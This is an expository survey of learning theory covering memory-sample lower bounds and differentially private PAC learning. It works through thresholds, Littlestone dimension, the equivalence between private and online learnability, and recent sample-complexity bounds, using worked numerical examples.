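The proof adds up, over the whole run, how much information the memory holds about each past example. To distinguish a constant stream of bits from a random one, the memory must hold a fixed amount of information about the stream, even when the stream is random. There are nk such streams, one for each entry of each group. The learner must keep information from one example through about k examples from other groups before the next example from the same group arrives. The total over the run is therefore of order nk·k, and dividing by the m steps gives an average of order nk²/m.

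The same bound, up to logarithmic factors, applies in the agnostic setting to several classes, including ORs of k two-bit ANDs and small neural networks with k hidden units. If a rule takes κ bits to write down, a learner with close to the minimum number of examples needs order nκ bits of memory, about enough to store the sample. As the number of examples m grows, the bound falls in proportion to 1/m, so these classes do not have the exponential barrier that parities have. Brown and colleagues suggest this need for memory as one reason why it helps to train a large network and then prune it, since the extra parameters can store information whose use becomes clear only later.

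*Multi-Pass Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Problems* (Li, Wang and Zhang, 2025) proved the conjecture that rereading the data is no better than getting fresh data. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound for q passes over m examples is the same as the bound for one pass over qm examples. *Multi-Pass Streaming Lower Bounds for Uniformity Testing* (Li and Lyu, 2025) found the same pattern when the task is to decide whether unlabelled draws come from the uniform distribution on N outcomes or from one at distance of order α from it. The product of bits of memory, draws and passes must be at least of order N/α², up to logarithmic factors. A tester that essentially counts how often a single outcome comes up reaches this bound with very little memory. For N = 1,000,000 and α = 0.1, it needs on the order of 100 million draws.

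### Planted patterns

Garg, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Approach to Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Detecting Planted Structures*, study data in which both the relevant positions and the relevant examples are hidden. In their main problem, the learner reads m random strings of n bits. Either all of them are pure coin tosses, or each string, with probability k/n, has 1s in k fixed but unknown positions. The learner has to tell which. With q passes, it needs at least order

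n³/(q·m·k⁴·log n) bits.

When there are enough strings, the learner can count the 1s. The pattern adds about mk²/(2n) to the total, which varies by chance by about √(mn)/2, so counting works once m is well above n³/k⁴. For n = 10,000 and k = 100, counting takes well over 10,000 strings and a counter of about 30 bits. With this many strings, the lower bound is tight up to logarithmic factors.

With m = n strings and a smaller pattern, the best one-pass method uses order n²/k² bits, again up to logarithmic factors, while the lower bound is of order n²/k⁴. If k is of order log n, the gap is logarithmic, and the learner needs n² bits up to such factors, about as many as the whole sample contains. Logarithmic factors can be large, though. For n = 10,000 and k = 14, n² is 100 million, but the lower-bound formula, with its logarithmic factors included, gives about 200 bits. The general theorem behind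 the lower bound also covers finding a bell curve whose mean is shifted in a few coordinates, and sparse principal component analysis, which looks for a few coordinates that vary together.

### Averaging takes more room than the average

A learner can estimate a mean by keeping a running average. Wu and colleagues show that estimating a mean takes little more memory than storing it when the mean is a single number, but not when it consists of many numbers.

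Estimating the probability p that a coin lands heads to within 1/M takes on the order of M² tosses, and keeping an exact count of the heads takes on the order of M² memory states. The estimate has only about M possible values, and Wu and colleagues find it with on the order of M states by using a counter that wraps around and working out the last digit first.

| Tosses | Heads expected | Counter restarts at | Counter shows | As a fraction |
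|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 480 | 400 | 80 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 120 | 200 | 120 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 0.3 |

The first fraction is the fractional part of 4p. It is nearer to 0 than to ½, so p is near a multiple of ¼, and the learner stores only that one bit. The second is the fractional part of 2p, which is nearer to ½ than to 0, so p is near ¼ or ¾. The third is p itself, from which the learner chooses ¼. At each stage the learner has one more bit to remember, but the counter is half as long, so the stored bits and the counter together never need more than 400 states. An exact count of the first 1,600 tosses would need 1,601. The full algorithm repeats each measurement and takes votes, which needs only four times as many states.

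Now suppose the unknown mean is a vector of k numbers with total length at most 1, and each observation adds an independent error of about 1 to every coordinate. For k = 1,000,000, a typical coordinate of the mean is about 0.001, and detecting it takes on the order of a million observations. Each coordinate then needs a counter with on the order of 1,000 states, or 10 bits. The final answer needs only a few bits per coordinate, because a vector of length 1 can't have many large entries and the learner can encode all the coordinates together. To save memory, the learner could work on the coordinates in groups and reuse the counters, but it would then ignore most of each observation and need more observations.

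Wu and colleagues prove that no other scheme escapes this trade-off. With b bits and m observations, the smallest possible squared error is, up to constant factors and never more than 1,

2^(−2b/k) + (k/m)·(1 + ln(ek)/(1 + b·ln 2/k)).

The first term is the error from storing the answer in limited memory. The second is the ordinary sampling error, k/m, multiplied by a penalty for limited working memory. For k = 1,000,000, the penalty is about 7 with two bits per coordinate and about 2 with twenty. To reach a fixed small error with order k observations, the learner therefore needs order k log k working bits, even though the answer fits in order k bits. This logarithmic gap is a proven property of the problem in this case, because the upper and lower bounds match in their dependence on m, k and b.

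When the number of observations is close to the smallest possible, the constants in the explicit lower bound on working memory make its k log k term positive only for k above about 10⁵⁵. For vectors of any practical size, the best known method uses the extra ten bits per coordinate, but no proof yet shows that they are necessary.

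## Which classes can be learned privately

A learner that discards nearly all its examples can still reveal one of them, because its output may be a copy of somebody's record. *Private Learning* (Nissim, 2017) illustrates this with a learner that estimates the threshold dose of vitamin C that prevents scurvy. Suppose eight people take daily doses of 2, 24, 57, 83, 121, 153, 176 and 182 milligrams, and the four on the lowest doses get scurvy and are labelled 0. A learner that returns the largest point labelled 0 outputs 83, which is a reasonable estimate of the threshold but tells anyone who reads it that a participant took exactly 83 milligrams and got scurvy.

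### What privacy requires

In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues defined *differential privacy* to rule out such leaks. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two samples S and S′ that differ in a single example, and for every set T of outputs,

Pr[A(S) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′) ∈ T] + δ.

The parameter ε limits how far one person's example can shift the probability of any outcome. At ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is 1.105, so an outcome with probability 0.2 on one sample has probability at most 0.221 + δ on the other. The parameter δ allows for rare events that are possible on one sample and nearly impossible on the other. Such events may reveal entire records, so δ has to be far below 1/m. For example, an algorithm that publishes one of its m records at random satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/m. Privacy is *pure* when δ = 0 and *approximate* when δ is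 positive. The scurvy learner fails the definition for every δ below 1, because changing the dose of 83 to 84 lowers the probability of the output 83 from 1 to 0.

Under pure privacy, replacing k examples changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(kε). Several of the proofs below depend on this property, known as *group privacy*.

A private PAC learner has to be accurate only when its sample is random and labelled by some rule in the class, but it has to be private on every sample, including those that no rule in the class fits. Its output may still predict that a stranger on a low dose of vitamin C will get scurvy. Differential privacy permits this because the prediction would have been about as likely without any one participant's data.

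### Any finite class

Kasiviswanathan, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *What Can We Learn Privately?*, combined differential privacy with Valiant's model and showed that every finite class H has a private learner. They used the *exponential mechanism*, which Frank McSherry and Kunal Talwar had developed for auctions. It outputs each rule h in H with probability proportional to e^(−εq(h)/2), where q(h) is the number of mistakes h makes on the sample. Rules with fewer mistakes are more likely to be chosen, but any rule can be.

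Changing one example changes each q(h) by at most 1. The weight of each rule therefore changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), and so does the sum of all the weights. The probability of any output changes by a factor of at most e^ε, so the mechanism is purely private.

For accuracy, note that the true rule makes no mistakes, so its weight is 1, and a rule with k mistakes has probability at most e^(−εk/2). Take a rule with error above α. Each example has a chance above α of being a mistake, which multiplies the bound by e^(−ε/2). On average, then, each example shrinks the bound by a factor of at most 1 − α(1 − e^(−ε/2)). Adding up over all the bad rules gives a chance of failure of at most |H|·e^(−αm(1 − e^(−ε/2))), and this is at most β when

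m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/β)) / (α(1 − e^(−ε/2))).

This is the counting bound for ordinary learning, multiplied by about 2/ε when ε is small. Learning the 10-bit conjunctions took 140 examples without privacy, and takes 356 at ε = 1 and 2,867 at ε = 0.1. In the agnostic setting, the private bound is of order (ln|H| + ln(1/β)) times the larger of 1/(εα) and 1/α², so privacy increases the bound by at most a constant factor when ε is at least α.

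A class of VC dimension d can label N points in at most about N^d ways, so every such class on a domain of N points has a private learner that uses on the order of d·log N examples. Without privacy, thresholds need 30 examples whatever N is, but this bound gives about 9,700 for N = 2⁶⁴ at ε = 0.1. The bound gives no guarantee on an infinite domain, which raises the question of whether the number of examples has to depend on N.

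### Parities and randomized answers

The exponential mechanism has to weigh every rule, which takes too long for a large class. For parities, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues found a fast private learner built on Gaussian elimination:

1. With probability 1/2, stop and output "fail".
2. Otherwise keep each example with probability ε/4 and discard the rest.
3. Solve the equations that the remaining examples give.
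4. Output a random solution, or "fail" if there is none.

An extra equation can leave the set of solutions unchanged, halve it, or empty it. If it halves the set, each remaining solution becomes twice as likely, but the learner uses that equation with probability only ε/4, so the overall change stays within a factor of e^ε. If it empties the set, the learner outputs "fail" instead. At ε = 0.1 this can raise the probability of failure from 0.5 to at most 0.5125, a small relative change because the learner already fails deliberately half the time. Repeating the procedure on separate batches and choosing among the results privately gives a proper PAC learner that uses on the order of n·log(1/β)/(εα) examples.

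Noisy parity, by contrast, seems to have no fast algorithm, so tolerating noise and preserving privacy are different demands, although both require that no single example matters much. Under cryptographic assumptions, some classes have a fast learner but no fast private one. Nissim describes a 2015 example by Mark Bun and Mark Zhandry, which uses thresholds on encrypted numbers whose encryption reveals only their order.

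All these learners require people to trust whoever collects the data. In the *local* model, people randomize their own records before handing them over. In a survey method that Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, respondents answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 2/3 and falsely with probability 1/3, which gives ε = ln 2. If the true share of yes is p, the expected share of yes answers is 1/3 + p/3, so an observed share of 40 percent gives an estimate of 20 percent.

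The collector can estimate averages in this way, and so can answer statistical queries. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues proved that it can do essentially nothing more. Under the privacy condition, changing the record changes the probability of any randomized answer by a factor of at most e^ε. A statistical-query learner can therefore simulate an answer by randomizing a dummy record and keeping the result with a probability based on how often real records would produce it. That frequency is an average over examples, so the learner can estimate it with a statistical query. Thus a class is learnable from individually randomized records if and only if it is learnable from statistical queries, and parities need exponentially many such records.

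### Single points

The class of *single points* shows most simply how much the choice between pure and approximate privacy matters. For each of N points, the class contains the rule that labels only that point 1, and its VC dimension is 1. Suppose a proper learner with pure privacy is given m copies of point i, all labelled 1. Only rule i has a small error on point i, so the learner must output it with probability above 1/2. The same holds for every other point j. The samples for i and j differ in m examples, so by group privacy the learner outputs rule j on the sample for i with probability at least e^(−εm)/2. The N − 1 rules other than i have a total probability below 1/2, so m must exceed ln(N − 1)/ε. For N = 2⁶⁴ and ε = 0.1, that is 444 examples, and for an infinite N no number is enough.

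An improper learner avoids this dependence on N. Before looking at the data, it draws a random list of rules, each of which labels every point 1 independently with probability α/4. At α = 0.1, a random rule labels the true point correctly with probability 1/40. Given that it does, its expected error on the other points is at most 0.025, so its error is at most 0.05 with probability at least 1/2. A list of 300 rules contains a rule with error at most 0.05 with probability nearly 98 percent. The exponential mechanism then chooses from these 300 rules, however large N is.

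Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2014) turned this trick into a general theory in *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Private Learners*. A *probabilistic representation* of a class is a way to draw a random finite set of rules so that, for every true rule and every D, with probability at least 3/4 the set contains a rule with error at most 1/4. The size of the representation is the logarithm of the number of rules in the largest set it can produce, and the *representation dimension* of the class is the smallest size of any such representation. For fixed α, β and ε, this dimension determines, up to a constant factor, how many examples a learner needs under pure privacy.

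The learner just described proves one half of the result. The other half starts with a purely private learner that uses m examples and runs it many times on one fixed, arbitrary sample. For any true rule, some sample makes the learner output a good rule with probability at least 1/2, so by privacy it outputs a good rule on the arbitrary sample with probability at least e^(−εm)/2. A large enough constant multiple of e^(εm) runs therefore produces a list that very probably contains a good rule, and the logarithm of the list's length is about εm.

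Under approximate privacy, a proper learner can use a sample whose size does not depend on N. The learner counts the positive examples at each point and adds random noise of order 1/ε to the gap between the two highest counts. It outputs the point with the highest count only if the noisy gap exceeds a threshold of order (1/ε)ln(1/δ). If changing one example can change which point has the highest count, the gap must be tiny, and the noise lifts it over the threshold with probability only about δ. For ε = 0.1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and α = 0.1, a few thousand draws give a point of probability above α enough positive examples to pass the threshold.

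### Thresholds

Vitaly Feldman and David Xiao proved that any purely private learner for thresholds, proper or improper, needs order log N examples, as many as the exponential mechanism uses. Under approximate privacy, far fewer examples are enough, but the number must still grow with N.

Bun, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Differentially Private Release and Learning of Threshold Functions*, reduced private learning of thresholds to a simpler task, the *interior point problem*. Given k data points from an ordered set of N elements, the algorithm must output an element of the set between the smallest and largest data points, inclusive. Without the privacy requirement, it could output any of the data points.

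An algorithm for this task yields a threshold learner. The learner takes the k/2 largest examples with label 0 and the k/2 smallest with label 1, privately finds a point within their range, and puts the cut-off there. This mislabels at most k/2 examples, so a sample of order k/α is enough. Conversely, a proper private threshold learner can find an interior point if we label the lower half of the data 0 and the upper half 1. An accurate threshold must fall between the smallest and largest points, since otherwise it would mislabel half the data.

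The number of examples needed depends on the *iterated logarithm*, log* N, which is the number of times you must apply the base-2 logarithm to N to get 1 or less. It grows without limit, but very slowly. It is 3 for 16, 4 for 65,536 and 5 for 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with 19,729 digits.

Bun, Nissim and colleagues proved that an approximately private algorithm for finding an interior point needs order log* N data points. With one data point and two possible values, the algorithm would have to name the data point, which privacy forbids. Each further data point increases the number of values the algorithm can handle at most exponentially. To see why, suppose we have an algorithm for three data points among all five-digit numbers and want to use it on two data points between 1 and 5, say 2 and 4.

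1. Draw a random five-digit number, say 38154.
2. For the data point 2, copy its first two digits and randomize the rest, which might give 38902. For the data point 4, copy four digits, which might give 38157.
3. Run the algorithm on all three numbers. It must name a number from 38154 to 38902, and every number in this range begins with 38.
4. Count how many leading digits the named number shares with 38154. For 38500 the answer is 2, and for 38156 it is 4.

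The answer is at least 2. It could exceed 4 only if the algorithm output 38154, and no other record contains that number's last digit. If we replaced that record, the algorithm could guess the digit with probability only 1/10, so privacy limits its chance of getting the digit right to at most e^ε/10 + δ. The answer is therefore very likely an interior point of the original data. Repeating this argument from the impossible case shows that, if ε = 0.1, δ is negligible and the algorithm must succeed with probability 0.95, two data points are too few for 100 values, three for 10¹⁰⁰ values and four for 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. For an infinite domain, no number of data points is enough.

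The upper bounds took a decade to come down to this level. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer proved a bound of about 8^(log* N) in 2013, and Bun, Nissim and colleagues reduced it to about 2^(log* N). *Privately Learning Thresholds* (2019), by Haim Kaplan and colleagues, reduced it to about (log* N)^1.5. *Õptimal Differentially Private Learning of Thresholds and Quasi-Concave Optimization* (2022), by Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, reached log* N, up to smaller factors. When log* N is 5, these bounds are 32,768, 32, 11 and 5, ignoring constants.

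The algorithm of Kaplan and colleagues shrinks the domain from N values to about log₂ N in each round. It arranges the N values as leaves of a binary tree and follows a path from the root down to a node that still contains a fixed number of data points. Let N = 16, with data points 3, 9, 10 and 11 and a path from the root (0–15) through 8–15 and 8–11 to 10–11. The last node on the path that contains 3 is at level 0, and the last that contains 9 is at level 2. The algorithm solves the interior point problem for these levels, leaving out 10 and 11 because they stay on the path to its end. Suppose it gets level 1. The node there covers 8 to 15 and contains some but not all of the data points, so at least one end of its range lies between two of them, in this case 8, which lies between 3 and 9.

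To choose privately between the two ends, the algorithm starts each round by setting aside a reserve of the smallest and largest data points. About log* N rounds are enough. Kaplan and colleagues divided the privacy allowance ε among the rounds, so the reserves had to grow with the number of rounds. Cohen and colleagues observed that each record ends up in only one reserve, so the privacy losses from different rounds should not add up. But deleting one record can push a neighbouring record into its reserve, which pushes another record into the next reserve, and so on. Adding random noise to the size of each reserve lets the runs with and without the deleted record match again after a few rounds, so the total privacy loss no longer grows with the number of rounds.

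| Examples needed, for fixed α, β, ε and δ | Single points among N | Thresholds on N points |
|---|---|---|
| Pure privacy, proper learner | order log N | order log N |
| Pure privacy, any output | constant | order log N |
| Approximate privacy | constant | order log* N, up to smaller factors |

Bun, Nissim and colleagues had proved their lower bound only for proper learners. The digit argument does not apply to improper learners, because their output need not have a single switching point. For several years it therefore seemed possible that an improper learner could succeed with a number of examples that did not depend on N.

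### Littlestone dimension

In general, a quantity from *online prediction*, a model without any distribution, determines which classes can be learned privately. Instances arrive one at a time, in an order an adversary may choose. The learner predicts each label and then sees the correct one, and the correct labels must all agree with some rule in the class. In the 1980s, Nick Littlestone determined how many mistakes the best learner makes in the worst case.

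A *mistake tree* is a binary tree with an instance at each internal node and two branches below it, one for each label. A class shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some rule in the class gives the instances on that path the labels of the branches taken. The *Littlestone dimension*, L, is the greatest depth of a complete tree that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters complete trees of every depth.

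The thresholds on the points 1 to 7 shatter a tree with point 4 at its root. If point 4 has label 1, the cut-off is at 4 or below, and the next node is point 2. If it has label 0, the next node is point 6. The third level consists of points 1, 3, 5 and 7. The eight paths correspond to the eight thresholds, so L = 3. For thresholds on N points, binary search gives a tree of depth about log₂ N. No class H can shatter a tree deeper than log₂|H|, because each path needs its own rule. Thresholds on the real line have infinite L, although their VC dimension is 1.

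An adversary can force L mistakes by presenting the instance at the root of the tree, declaring the prediction wrong, moving down the matching branch and repeating. The learner can also limit its mistakes to L. For each new instance, it splits the surviving rules by the label they give and predicts the label of the part with the larger Littlestone dimension. The two parts cannot both have the same dimension as the whole, because joining their trees under the new instance would then give a tree deeper than that dimension allows. So each wrong prediction leaves a set of rules with a smaller dimension, which can happen at most L times.

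Single points have L = 1, since a learner that predicts 0 until it sees a 1 makes at most one mistake. Parities on n bits have L = n. Linear subspaces of dimension at most k have L = k, whatever the dimension of the surrounding space. The learner predicts 1 only for points in the span of the positive examples so far, and every mistake enlarges that span by one dimension. According to *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (Bun, Livni and Moran, 2020), any class defined by polynomial equations of a fixed degree has finite L. Classes defined by inequalities can have infinite L, as halfspaces do because they contain the thresholds.

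Learning with pure privacy always takes at least order L examples, and sometimes many more. *Differentially Private PAC Learning* (Joseph, 2020) reports an example from Feldman and Xiao, a class built from lines with coordinates modulo a prime p. This class has L = 2, but learning it takes order log p examples with pure privacy and a number independent of p with approximate privacy.

### Why infinite Littlestone dimension rules out privacy

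Alon, Livni and colleagues proved in *Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) that every approximately private threshold learner, proper or improper, needs order log* N examples. The theorem holds for ε = 0.1 and for error and failure probability as large as 1/16.

Suppose the learner uses m examples, with label 0 on the lower half and 1 on the upper half. The probability that its output labels a further point 1 could depend in a complicated way on the exact positions of all the points. Ramsey's theorem lets us choose a large set of points on which this probability depends, approximately, only on the points' order. The simplest case of the theorem is that any six people include three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. In general, if we colour every subset of a given size in a large enough set, using a fixed number of colours, then some large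 part of the set has all its subsets of that size in one colour.

Here the small subsets are the sets of m + 1 points. The colour of a set lists, for each of its points, the probability that the learner labels that point 1 after training on the other m, rounded to a multiple of 1/(100m). On a part of the domain where all these sets have the same colour, the probability that the learner labels a new point 1 depends only, up to rounding, on how many examples lie below it. Some such part has size at least the m-fold logarithm of N, divided by a factor that depends only on m.

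Let k be the number of points in this part. The learner has to label low examples mostly 0 and high ones mostly 1, so the probability of the label 1 rises from at most about 1/3 to at least about 2/3 across the m examples. It must therefore jump by at least 1/(4m) between the two sides of some example x. The other examples can be placed to leave a long gap, with x at any of about k places inside it. The output gives the label 1 a little less often just below x than just above it, so anyone with many independent outputs for the same sample could find x by binary search.

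Privacy limits the number of places, about k, that the search can tell apart. Let D be the number of outputs that the search needs, which is of order m², up to logarithmic factors. The samples for two positions of x differ in only one example, so moving x changes the probability of any result of the search by a factor of at most about e^(0.1D). The search finds the place of x with probability at least 2/3, so wherever x is, the search must name each place with probability at least e^(−0.1D)/2. These probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so k is at most of order e^(0.1D). If log* N were much larger than m, the m-fold logarithm of N would exceed this bound, which is a contradiction, so the sample size m must be at least of order log* N.

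The result extends to all classes through a theorem that Saharon Shelah proved in mathematical logic in the 1970s. A class of Littlestone dimension L contains at least about log₂ L thresholds, meaning points x₁, x₂, … and rules h₁, h₂, … such that hᵢ gives xⱼ the label 1 exactly when i ≤ j. Any private learner for the class would also learn these thresholds, so it needs at least on the order of log* L examples. If L is infinite, the class contains arbitrarily long lists of thresholds, so no private learner exists.

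### From few mistakes to a repeated answer

Alon and colleagues left the converse open. Bun, Livni and Moran proved it, showing that every class with finite L has an approximately private learner. Their proof uses a property they called *global stability*. A learner is globally stable for a distribution D if there is a single rule h that it outputs with probability at least η on a fresh random sample, where η is fixed in advance. Replicable learning requires a stronger form of this property.

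For single points, a learner can output the all-0 rule unless its sample contains a point labelled 1, in which case it outputs the rule for that point. For a given true rule it has only two possible outputs, so one of them has probability at least 1/2. The usual threshold learner sets its threshold at the smallest positive example. On a continuous distribution that is a different number every time, so this learner is not stable at all.

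If a stable learner always fits its sample, the rule it repeats is also accurate. Suppose the learner outputs the rule h with probability at least η when given m random examples. If h has error α, it fits all m examples with probability at most e^(−αm). The learner outputs h only when h fits, so η ≤ e^(−αm), and h has error at most ln(1/η)/m. For η = 0.01 and m = 100, that is under 5 percent.

Such a learner can be made private by running it on many separate samples and counting how often it outputs each rule. Each person's example affects only one run, so it changes at most one output. The noisy test used for single points can therefore privately release the rules that appear often, and h is very likely among them. The exponential mechanism then picks an accurate rule from this short list, using fresh examples. This takes on the order of 1/η runs, up to factors that depend on ε and δ.

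The remaining step is to build a stable learner from an online learner that makes at most L mistakes. Suppose the online learner has processed a random sample. If it made L mistakes, the rule it would use next must be the true one, because otherwise another example could force one more mistake. So if samples with L mistakes are reasonably common, the learner will often arrive at the true rule.

Now suppose that the learner typically makes L − 1 mistakes. Let f₁ and f₂ be the rules it learns from two independent samples. If they are the same rule at least a quarter of the time, some rule comes up with probability at least a quarter, and the learner is stable. If they usually differ, we choose an instance on which they disagree and toss a coin for its label. One of the rules gets this label wrong, and we add the labelled instance to the sample that produced that rule. Half the time the coin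 gives the true label, so the online learner has made its L-th mistake on correctly labelled data, and its rule is the true one.

If the learner typically makes still fewer mistakes, the same contest is repeated in rounds, like a knockout tournament, and the winner of each round gets an extra mistake. The argument works only if all the coins are right, and their number doubles with each round. The probability that the proof guarantees is therefore tiny for large L, but always positive. At L = 3 it is 1/2,048. The number of examples needed was therefore doubly exponential in L, and later work has reduced it to nearly linear.

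### The match with online prediction

Together the two theorems show that a class has an approximately private learner if and only if L is finite. The same condition determines whether online prediction is possible with a bounded number of mistakes, even though the online learner faces an adversary and the private learner gets a random sample. When L is finite, an online learner changes its hypothesis only a bounded number of times, so different samples often lead to the same rule, and an output that many samples share reveals little about any of them. When L is infinite, the class contains long lists of thresholds, and an accurate rule must depend so closely on the examples near the cut-off that it reveals them.

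A class can be learned under approximate differential privacy exactly when it can be learned online with a bounded number of mistakes, but this equivalence gives little information about the number of examples private learning needs. For thresholds on N = 2⁶⁴ points, an adversary can force 64 mistakes in online learning, while private learning needs a number of examples of order log* N, where log* N is 5.

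The equivalence also implies that, in principle, any class that can be learned with a weak privacy guarantee can be learned with a strong one. Suppose a class has a learner with ε = 0.1, error α = 1/16, failure probability β = 1/16, and δ slightly below 1/m², where m is the number of examples. By the theorem of Alon and colleagues, the class has finite Littlestone dimension. Bun, Livni and Moran then give a learner for any positive ε, δ, α and β, even a δ that shrinks exponentially with m. This argument does not convert the weak learner into a strong one, and whether a direct conversion exists was an open problem when they published.

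*On the Equivalence between Online and Private Learnability beyond Binary Classification* (2020) uses the same stability argument to prove that finite Littlestone dimension is also enough for private learning with more than two labels, provided the number of labels is finite. *Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning'* (2024) considers *partial* classes, whose rules may leave some instances without a label. It applies Ramsey's method directly to mistake trees and shows that a privately learnable partial class must have finite Littlestone dimension. A proof using thresholds would not have worked, because some partial classes contain only short lists of thresholds and still have no private learner. Whether every partial class with finite Littlestone dimension has a private learner was still open in 2024.

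## How many examples private learning needs

A class has an approximately private learner exactly when its Littlestone dimension L is finite, but the proofs left a huge gap between the lower and upper bounds on the number of examples needed. Every private learner needs at least order d + log* L examples, and the first general learner used a number doubly exponential in L. For L = 10, log* L is 3, while 2^(2^L) has more than 300 digits. The bounds below treat α, β, ε and δ as fixed unless they appear in the formula.

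### From guessing to L log L

The 2020 learner of Bun, Livni and Moran needed many examples because it guessed labels by tossing coins, and every guess had to be right. In 2021 Ghazi, Golowich, Kumar and Manurangsi avoided the guesses and reduced the bound to about L⁶ examples, where L is the Littlestone dimension of the class.

Suppose two sets of surviving rules have the same Littlestone dimension r, and each predicts the label whose part has the larger dimension, as the online learner does. Suppose also that at a point x the first set predicts 0 and the second predicts 1. Among the rules that belong to both sets, those that label x 1 lie in the lower-dimension part of the first set, and those that label x 0 lie in the lower-dimension part of the second. Both groups therefore have dimension below r. Whichever label is right, keeping only the shared rules that agree with it lowers the dimension,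 and this can happen at most L times.

*Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (Lyu, 2025) simplified the method and reduced the bound to about L⁵. The new version splits the data into separate batches and, for each batch, keeps the rules with a low error on that batch. The permitted error is multiplied by 1 − 1/(3L) at each of about L stages. If the batches are large enough, a rule's error hardly differs between them, so a rule dropped for one batch at one stage is dropped for all of them by the next.

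*Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (Moran and Yan, October 2026) reached order L log L with a different method. The last column of the table ignores constants, and the rows for 2021 and 2025 also ignore logarithms.

| Year | Order of the upper bound | At L = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | doubly exponential in L | 10³⁰⁸ |
| 2021 | L⁶ | 1,000,000 |
| 2025 | L⁵ | 100,000 |
| 2026 | L log L | 23 |

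### A bonus for smaller answers

The ordinary exponential mechanism chooses from a list of rules fixed before the data arrive. This list can be infinite even when L is small. For example, suppose each rule labels a vector 1 exactly when it lies in a particular linear subspace of dimension at most k, inside a space of dimension D. This class has d = L = k, but over the real numbers it contains infinitely many rules. A list built from the data would be finite, but a candidate may be on it only because of one person's example, and outputting that candidate would expose the person.

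Moran and Yan's *structural exponential mechanism* builds the list from the data anyway and makes such candidates very unlikely:

1. Keep only the vectors with label 1.
2. List every subspace V of dimension at most k that some of these vectors span, including the zero subspace.
3. Let q(V) be the number of kept vectors that V contains.
4. Output V with probability proportional to exp((ε/2)·[q(V) + λ(D − dim V)]), where λ = 1 + (2/ε)ln(8/δ).

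The second term in the square bracket is a bonus of λ points for every dimension that V does not use. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, λ is about 319. Suppose that there are 1,000 positive examples, of which 999 lie on one line and one lies off it. Leaving out the part of the bonus that all candidates share, the totals are:

| Candidate | Vectors covered | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane through all the vectors | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
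| Line through the 999 | 999 | 319 | 1,318 |
| Line through the odd vector | 1 | 319 | 320 |
| Zero subspace | 0 | 638 | 638 |

The learner almost always outputs the line through the 999 vectors, which misses one example in a thousand. The plane fits every example, but it would drop off the list if the owner of the odd vector withdrew. Its total is 318 points lower than the line's, so the learner is about eight million times less likely to output it, a factor of exactly δ/8. If 500 of the vectors lay off the line, the learner would almost always output the plane, and no single withdrawal could remove it from the list.

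The same comparison works in general. Suppose that deleting the vector u makes V vanish. The other sample vectors in V then span a subspace W that is one dimension smaller and is also on the list. V covers one more vector than W but scores λ points less, so its weight is δ/8 times that of W. Since V must be the span of W and u, no two vanishing candidates share the same W. The vanishing candidates therefore have at most δ/8 of the total weight between them, and approximate privacy permits events this rare. Every other candidate's score changes by at most one point, as in the ordinary mechanism.

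For accuracy, note that every candidate lies inside the true subspace, so the learner never labels a true 0 as 1. With probability at least 1 − β, the number of positive examples that it misses, out of m, is at most

(2/ε)·[k ln(16/δ) + k ln(em/k) + ln(1/β)].

For k = 10, m = 100,000 and β = 0.05, with the same ε and δ, that is about 5,400, or 5.4 percent. A sample of order (k log(1/(αεδ)) + log(1/β))/(αε) is therefore enough, whatever the dimension D of the surrounding space. Even without privacy, the number of examples must grow in proportion to k. An earlier method by Haim Kaplan and colleagues needed on the order of k² examples but ran fast, whereas Moran and Yan make no claim about running time.

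For other classes, a *rank* takes the place of D − dim V. It measures how much Littlestone dimension remains after we fix a rule's labels on a few points. For example, the class of single points of an infinite domain has L = 1. Fixing the label 0 at any one point leaves infinitely many rules, whose dimension is still 1, so the all-0 rule has rank 1. Fixing the label 1 at a point leaves only one rule, so each single-point rule has rank 0. The learner therefore outputs the all-0 rule unless some point has enough positive examples to outweigh the bonus.

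Moran and Yan choose the candidates so that whenever one vanishes, another of higher rank remains that gives the same labels on the rest of the sample. For subspaces, each remaining candidate stands in for at most one vanished one. In general, it can stand in for up to (4(L + 1))^t candidates whose rank is t lower. The bonus has to outweigh them all, so λ grows by an amount of order (log L)/ε. Ranks run from 0 to L, and the total cost is

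(L log(L/(αεδ)) + log(1/β))/(αε),

up to a constant factor. Some classes have d = L and need order L examples even without privacy, so no bound that depends on L alone could be better by more than the logarithm.

### The log-star conjecture

For many classes, d is far smaller than L. Thresholds, for example, have d = 1 however large L is, and learning them privately takes only of order log* L examples, up to smaller factors. Several researchers therefore considered the conjecture that the number of examples needed to learn a class privately is at most a polynomial in d and log* L.

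Yan (2025), in *An Õptimal Differentially Private Learner for Concept Classes with VC Dimension 1*, proved it for all classes with d = 1. The instances in such a class form a tree, and each rule assigns the label 1 to the instances on a path down from the root. In one example, x₁ lies below the root, x₄ and x₅ lie below x₁, and x₇ lies below x₅. The true rule labels x₁, x₅ and x₇ with 1.

1. Split the sample into batches. In each batch, find the instances that must have label 1 given the batch's examples. One batch might determine only x₁, and another all of x₁, x₅ and x₇. These instances always lie on the true path.
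2. Privately choose a depth in the middle of those that the batches reached, here 2.
3. Among the nodes at that depth, x₄ and x₅, choose one that many batches determined. This can only be x₅, because x₄ is not on the true path.
4. Output the rule for x₁ and x₅. It lies between the rules for x₁ alone and for all three, which are both accurate, so it is accurate too.

The second step solves the interior point problem. The tree's depth is at most about 2^(L + 1), so this step needs on the order of log* L batches, up to smaller factors.

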